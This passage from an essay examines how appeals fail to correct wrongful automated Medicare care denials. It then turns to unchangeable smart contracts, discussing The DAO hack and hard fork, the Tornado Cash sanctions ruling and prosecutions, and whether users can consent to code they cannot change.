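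The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suspicious, but the company could have been refusing more care that patients did not need. The case has not yet reached that question. In August 2026, according to *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence.

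### What happens to 1,000 denials

The original complaint alleged that nH Predict was wrong 90 per cent of the time, based on patients winning about nine in ten appeals. It also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. On those figures, 1,000 denials would lead to about two appeals, whose outcomes are weak evidence about the other 998 cases.

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the denials appealed.

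Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal. Insurers reversed 93 of these and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885. Suppose for now that every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld one was right. The share of wrong denials that appeals corrected then depends on how many of the 885 were wrong.

| Share of the 885 that were wrong | Errors left in place | Share of all errors corrected |
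|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 5% | 44 | 68% |
| 10.5% | 93 | 50% |
| 20% | 177 | 34% |
| 50% | 443 | 17% |
| 80.7% (as on appeal) | 714 | 12% |

If *a* is the share of denials that people appeal, *s* the share of appeals that succeed and *q* the share of unappealed denials that are wrong, appeals correct *as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*q*) of the errors. Although over 80 per cent of appeals succeeded, most errors would remain if just over one in ten unappealed denials was wrong. Raising the success rate to 100 per cent would correct only 22 more of every 1,000 denials, while doubling the number of appeals at the same success rate would correct another 93.

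### The people who did not appeal

As in aged care, people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and so are patients whose doctors are willing to do the paperwork. The last row of the table instead assumes that unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. In the row where 20 per cent of the 885 unappealed denials were wrong, 270 of all 1,000 denials were wrong and 730 were right. About a third of the people with wrong denials appealed, compared with 3 per cent of the others. That difference is enough to produce an 81 per cent success rate on appeal when only 27 per cent of all denials were wrong.

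The bias can also run the other way. A woman recovering from a stroke may have an excellent case but be too unwell to pursue it. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that the company counts on patients' impaired health and lack of knowledge and resources to keep them from appealing (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025).

The success rate of appeals is also an imperfect measure of error. KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked documents needed to justify the treatment. An insurer that refused an incomplete request and approved it once the missing documents arrived may have been right both times. Insurers may have wrongly upheld other denials. A reversal counts as a success even if it comes too late to help. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No* describes how Indiana's automated system cut off Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while in hospital. She won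 her appeal the day after she died.

Estimating how many unappealed denials are wrong requires checking a sample chosen without regard to who appealed. The inspector general of the US health department checked such a sample of denials from June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the denied prior authorization requests, or 130 in every 1,000, had met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures for 2019 imply about 75 appeals and 60 reversals per 1,000 denials. Even if all 60 reversals were among the 130 mistakes, appeals would have left about 70 in place, more than half.

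The estimate is rough, because the sample came from the largest insurers in a single week, while KFF's figures cover the whole year. It also implies that 87 per cent of the denials were correct under Medicare's rules, which a reader would not guess from the success rate of appeals alone.

Insurers have a financial reason to tolerate wrongful refusals. On the 2024 figures, an insurer that wrongly refused 1,000 treatments costing $1,000 each would pay for about 93 of them after appeals and save $907,000, less the cost of handling the appeals. An insurer with a careless program would therefore lose little by keeping it, unless a regulator imposed a penalty or patients changed plans. This doesn't show that any insurer refuses care on purpose.

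Outside review can improve how insurers handle appeals themselves. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent body. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes the inspector general's suggestion that this gives insurers a reason to review the first appeal carefully. In 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67 per cent of the standard denials that people appealed, compared with 47 per cent in Medicaid plans and 43 per cent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review.

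The rules require insurers to publish percentages, not counts, so the new figures do not include the number of people who appealed. Without that number, nobody can repeat the calculation per 1,000 denials for 2025. An insurer that reports a success rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026) reports that the inspector general found insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for nursing facilities in June 2024, with rates ranging from 0.4 to 23 per cent among insurers. Some of the gap may reflect different patients and paperwork. If most of it does not, a patient's chance of getting a bed depends heavily on which company insures her, and winning one appeal does not change that.

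### Paying contractors for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs itself through the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), seldom required approval in advance. In January 2026 CMS began testing a wider requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections into the spine. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. In its invitation to applicants, CMS estimated that waste accounts for a quarter of American health spending.

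According to the Government Accountability Office's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient and then submit a claim for the company to review. If the company refuses approval and the doctor treats the patient anyway, Medicare's ordinary claims contractor must deny the claim, and the doctor or patient can then use the existing appeals process. A doctor can also resubmit a refused request, but an appeal requires a denied claim, so a patient whose doctor won't risk going unpaid cannot appeal.

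The companies receive a share of the spending they avert, but CMS added safeguards. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that a clinician must review every refusal and that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. The National Law Review adds that the company also goes unpaid if it approves a resubmitted request within 120 days. Under these rules, a company loses its payment for a wrong refusal only when someone appeals or resubmits the request. If appeals and resubmissions reversed 93 refusals in 1,000, the company would still receive its share for the other 907. Low quality scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10 per cent, according to EFF, the digital rights group that sued CMS for the programme's records.

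Those records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. EFF's account doesn't include the results of appeals. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. It told Zyter, in Arizona, that no decision letters had gone out. The companies mostly blamed a rushed start, and Zyter said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews.

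Human review had more effect in Texas. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62 per cent of requests there were approved at first and 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest. The physicians therefore approved about 58 per cent (22 of every 38) of the requests that had failed the first stage. Reviewers who merely signed off on the program's results would not have changed so many. But patients had to wait for this review, and the first stage screens requests poorly if physicians reverse most of its refusals.

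Congress has not settled the programme's future. In May the GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the programme, but Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that leaves it running and expires on 11 December 2026.

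WISeR has also affected patients who never received a refusal. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study in which Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15 per cent from their earlier level, and the other services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said that they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeals will not settle this, because some of these patients' doctors may have stopped requesting the services, which leaves no refusal to appeal.

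## Code that nobody can stop

In every system described so far, someone could have changed the result, even if that person refused to or never heard of the case. Some programmers have built software whose results nobody can change, because they think the power to change them endangers the people who rely on the software.

### A program that holds the money

A *blockchain* is a record of transactions that many independent computers store and update together, so no single owner can alter it. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold digital money and pay it out under fixed conditions. An insurer could put money into one that pays a traveller if a data feed reports her flight as three hours late. No claims officer reviews her case, so if the feed confuses her flight with another, the program applies its rule to the wrong flight.

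Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract", wrote on his blog, Unenumerated, that the vending machine is a very old example, supposedly going back to coin-operated holy water dispensers in Ptolemaic Egypt. A vending machine has an owner who can open it and return a customer's coin, but defenders of smart contracts are most interested in the ones that have no owner.

### What nobody controls, nobody can abuse

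In *Things as authorities*, an October 2006 essay on Unenumerated, Szabo argued that clocks, scales, locks and cash registers are authorities too, and often more trustworthy than people. Two strangers can trade because both accept the reading on the scale. He quoted a character in a Roman comedy who curses the inventor of the sundial because he can no longer eat when he is hungry. Szabo thought such complaints were misplaced because the real danger comes from people who try to take advantage of strangers.

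A reply below the essay, apparently also by Szabo, describes the ideal as an object that no person or group can manipulate, however powerful. His example is a pulsar, a star whose radio pulses reach Earth at regular intervals, so anyone with the right receiver can tell the time from it. By contrast, he mentions stories of employers who controlled the only clock in the factory and added a few minutes to every hour, which became impossible once some workers carried watches. His earlier *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (2001) makes the related argument that a system has a weakness wherever it depends on someone being trustworthy.

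Sparks and Jayaram valued automation because it frees people from an official's will, but they still had to worry about whoever could reprogram the machine. Code that nobody can reprogram removes that worry. British sub-postmasters, who had to accept the figures from the Horizon accounting system, would have understood the appeal of such code.

But a pulsar only helps people tell the time. Another reader of Szabo's essay distinguished a device that announces that interest is due from one that announces it has just paid the interest. The first resembles what Hobbes called counsel, which people may ignore, but the second leaves them nothing to obey or disobey. Somebody also has to write the program, and if nobody can change it afterwards, nobody can correct the writer's mistakes.

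In his reply, Szabo adds the qualification that someone without a receiver can ask many independent people for the time, and the liars among them cannot deceive her if more than half are honest. A blockchain similarly depends on agreement among its computers. No single person can rewrite the record, but a large enough group can agree to, as happened in 2016.

### A fund without managers

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund made of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. According to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity* (2020), more than 11,000 people contributed over $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. They received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. The DAO had no managers, and Hinkes notes in *The Limits of Code Deference* (2021) that its founders had not incorporated it anywhere.

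Fortune (2026) compares the flaw in the fund's program to a cash machine that pays out before it updates the customer's balance. Suppose a member with 100 ether in the fund asked to withdraw it. The program checked her balance, sent her the 100 ether, and only then reduced her balance to zero. But the account that received the money could itself be a program, which requested another 100 as soon as the first payment arrived. Because her balance still stood at 100, the fund paid her again. After 30 rounds she would have 3,000 ether.

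In June 2016 someone used a flaw in The DAO's code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $60 million. According to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), the designer of the programming language had reviewed the code beforehand but had not prevented the problem.

Morris (2016) quotes an open letter, supposedly from the attacker, who said they had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. The DAO's published terms gave this argument some support, because they stated that the code contained all the terms and prevailed over any explanation on the website. Porter Wright points out that a withdrawal the code allows can be theft only if the members also had some agreement outside the code, since otherwise the attacker had performed the contract.

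The law firm nevertheless expects courts to look outside the code, because most people cannot read it and rely on someone else's explanation. If a vending machine advertises two drinks for a dollar and its mechanism delivers one, the seller has broken the contract even though the machine worked as built. English judges similarly held in 1582 that a deed did not bind a man named Thoroughgood because someone had explained it to him wrongly. On this reasoning, The DAO's members had agreed to a fund that paid each of them their own share.

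It is also unclear how many members agreed to the published terms. Porter Wright writes that participants accepted them on signing up, but Hinkes observes that buyers could send ether to the program without clicking on any agreement.

### The override that was not in the code

The code prevented the attacker from moving the ether for 27 days. On the first day, the Ethereum Foundation (2016), which supports the blockchain's development, proposed that the people running Ethereum's computers install software to freeze the ether. Under that plan, members would have recovered about 0.70 ether for each one they had invested, according to Hacking Distributed. But the freeze would have let attackers overload the network with useless work.

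The alternative was a *hard fork*, a change in the blockchain's rules that older software would reject. Wilcke (2016) explained in *To fork or not to fork* that, at a fixed point in the blockchain, the new software would move all the ether in The DAO and its offshoots to another smart contract, from which members could withdraw one ether for every 100 tokens. This left The DAO's code unchanged and made a single exception to the rules for moving ether.

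Wilcke wrote that no single body, including the foundation, could make the decision, so holders of ether voted by sending empty transactions to a "yes" or a "no" address. The P2P Foundation's *DAO Hack* reports that about 85 per cent of the participating addresses voted yes, while Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* gives 87 per cent. Both figures exclude everyone who did not vote. The vote only determined the default setting in the most important software, and opponents could still switch the change off.

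On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 per cent of miners, whose computers added new transactions to the record, were following the changed version. He added that members had already received about 4.5 million ether.

A minority kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic. They believed that "code is law" and that even reversing a crime would break this principle. They also complained that some influential supporters of the change had money in The DAO, according to Fortune (2016). The Ethereum Classic project still maintains that the change was unnecessary, because rescuers had already recovered 70 per cent of the ether and could have recovered the rest.

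The DAO therefore had an override, but only the community as a whole could use it, and using it had serious drawbacks. Everyone who owned ether before the change now owned coins on two blockchains. Buterin (2016) warned in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that somebody could copy a payment from one blockchain to the other, so users had to separate their coins first. The change also weakened the main promise of smart contracts. On the day of the attack, Hacking Distributed had asked how such contracts would be better than paper ones if people could reverse them.

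Not everyone could use this override. The attacker held ether worth about 4 per cent of Ethereum's $1.5 billion market value, enough to threaten the whole system. Someone who lost $600 through a flaw in another program could hardly persuade thousands of people to install new software for her. The procedure would also fail as an appeal process, because many of those voting may have had money at stake and nobody had to hear the other side.

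These events fit Hart's theory better than the slogan "code is law". Which record counted depended on the rule that the people running the computers accepted, and after July 2016 two groups accepted different rules. Those who stayed with the old record let the attacker's withdrawal stand because the rules had produced it, whatever they thought of him. They obeyed because of a principle they could state and defend, so their obedience was not irreducible.

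### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, software that hides who paid whom. If five people each put 100 ether into a pool and later use secret keys to withdraw it to new accounts, an observer cannot easily match the withdrawals to the deposits. In 2020, its developers went further than those of The DAO by irreversibly giving up their power to alter or remove at least twenty of the mixer's smart contracts, including the pools. More than 1,100 volunteers took part in the process.

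In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. That barred Americans from using it, and six users sued. One of them had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the plaintiffs. The sanctions law lets the President block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable pools, and even the sanctions had not kept the North Koreans out.

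The Treasury replied that its own definition of property covered contracts and services. Willett answered that a contract takes at least two parties, and that here "there is no party with which to contract". The lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine's owner can refill, unplug or destroy it, and nobody could do any of this to the pools. The pools were not a service either, because a service involves human effort and the code was only a tool. Willett acknowledged the drawbacks of leaving such software outside the sanctions power, but held that only Congress could change the law.

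The ruling comes close to finding that there is some software that nobody can answer for. A department can adopt its program's outputs as its own, whereas nobody at Tornado Cash could do the same for what the pools did, or reverse it. However, the court was interpreting one word in a sanctions law, and did not ask whether anyone had a duty to accept the results or was to blame for them. The law firm BCLP says the reasoning probably does not apply to the many similar organisations that keep some control over their software.

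Developers need some control over their software to repair mistakes, but keeping that control may expose the software to sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires the smart contracts of decentralised organisations to "be capable of upgrade or amendment", and warns that complying could allow the Treasury to sanction them.

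The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but prosecutors continued to pursue its developers. A Dutch court had convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and to evade sanctions.

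DL News' *Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm faces retrial* reports that prosecutors asked for a second trial on those charges less than a week after the Treasury acknowledged that mixers can serve "legitimate financial privacy purposes". Storm's request that the judge acquit him was still pending when she postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

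The prosecutions do not contradict the Fifth Circuit's ruling, because a person can be held responsible for releasing something he can no longer stop. The developers also kept some power over other parts of Tornado Cash, such as a register of intermediaries who helped users withdraw their money anonymously. The next jury will decide whether Storm committed the more serious crimes, if the case gets that far. But even a conviction would not help someone who wanted a pool to return her money, because Storm cannot make it do so.

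### Agreeing in advance

People choose to use smart contracts, whereas Mr D never chose the system that ended his visa. If they know that nobody can change the results, they may have agreed to accept them. Hinkes calls this "code deference" and explains why organisations that run on smart contracts want it. A single lawsuit could require them to freeze a program that thousands of others rely on. That may be impossible, since a court can give orders only to people.

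The argument for consent is strongest when companies with lawyers deal with one another. By February 2020, Porter Wright reports, nine insurers and eight reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had concluded 30 reinsurance contracts through an application built on smart contracts. Such a company could sensibly accept some wrong results. Suppose it settles 1,000 claims a year automatically and saves $200 on each, but one of them goes wrong and costs it $50,000. It is still $150,000 a year better off, and it would lose much of that if either side could reopen any settlement.

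But the calculation works only for mistakes the company can foresee. If the program also has a one in ten chance each year of a flaw that costs $5 million, the expected loss is another $500,000, and the company should refuse. The DAO's members could not have made this calculation because they did not know about the flaw. They had accepted the risk of bad investments, which is different from agreeing that anyone who found a programming mistake could keep their money.

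Consent also binds only those who give it. In *Rensel v. Centra Tech*, a US court held that a buyer of digital tokens was not bound by the arbitration clause on the seller's website, because he had sent his money directly to the program without accepting the terms. A program can affect even people who never chose to use it. Willett noted that anyone can send someone money through Tornado Cash without the recipient's agreement, which could have put the recipient in breach of the sanctions.

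Hinkes doubts that people can validly promise never to challenge a program's results. He thinks that without significant legal reform, no contract or code can prevent a lawsuit. The nearest precedent comes from companies that exchanged orders by computer before blockchains existed. They promised not to dispute a contract merely because they had made it electronically, and there is little evidence that anyone successfully challenged such a promise in court. But they could still dispute what happened under the contract.

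Later organisations have been more careful than The DAO. The LAO, a Delaware company, treats what its code does as if a majority of its members had approved it in writing. Australian law similarly treats a computer's visa decisions as the minister's own, but the LAO's members agreed to their rule. Members of MetaCartel Ventures, another Delaware company, promise, as far as the law allows, not to sue over the code's results, but the company treats "exceptional" results as errors and sends them to an internal dispute procedure.

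MetaCartel's arrangement is easier to defend, because its members do not have to foresee every flaw when they join. Nobody holds power over the users of unchangeable code, which partly answers Pettit's objection to relying on consent, but a member who finds a mistake has nobody to ask for a correction. Hinkes expects promises not to sue to make suing costly enough to settle all but a narrow set of cases, so even a clause that would fail in court may stop most members from suing.
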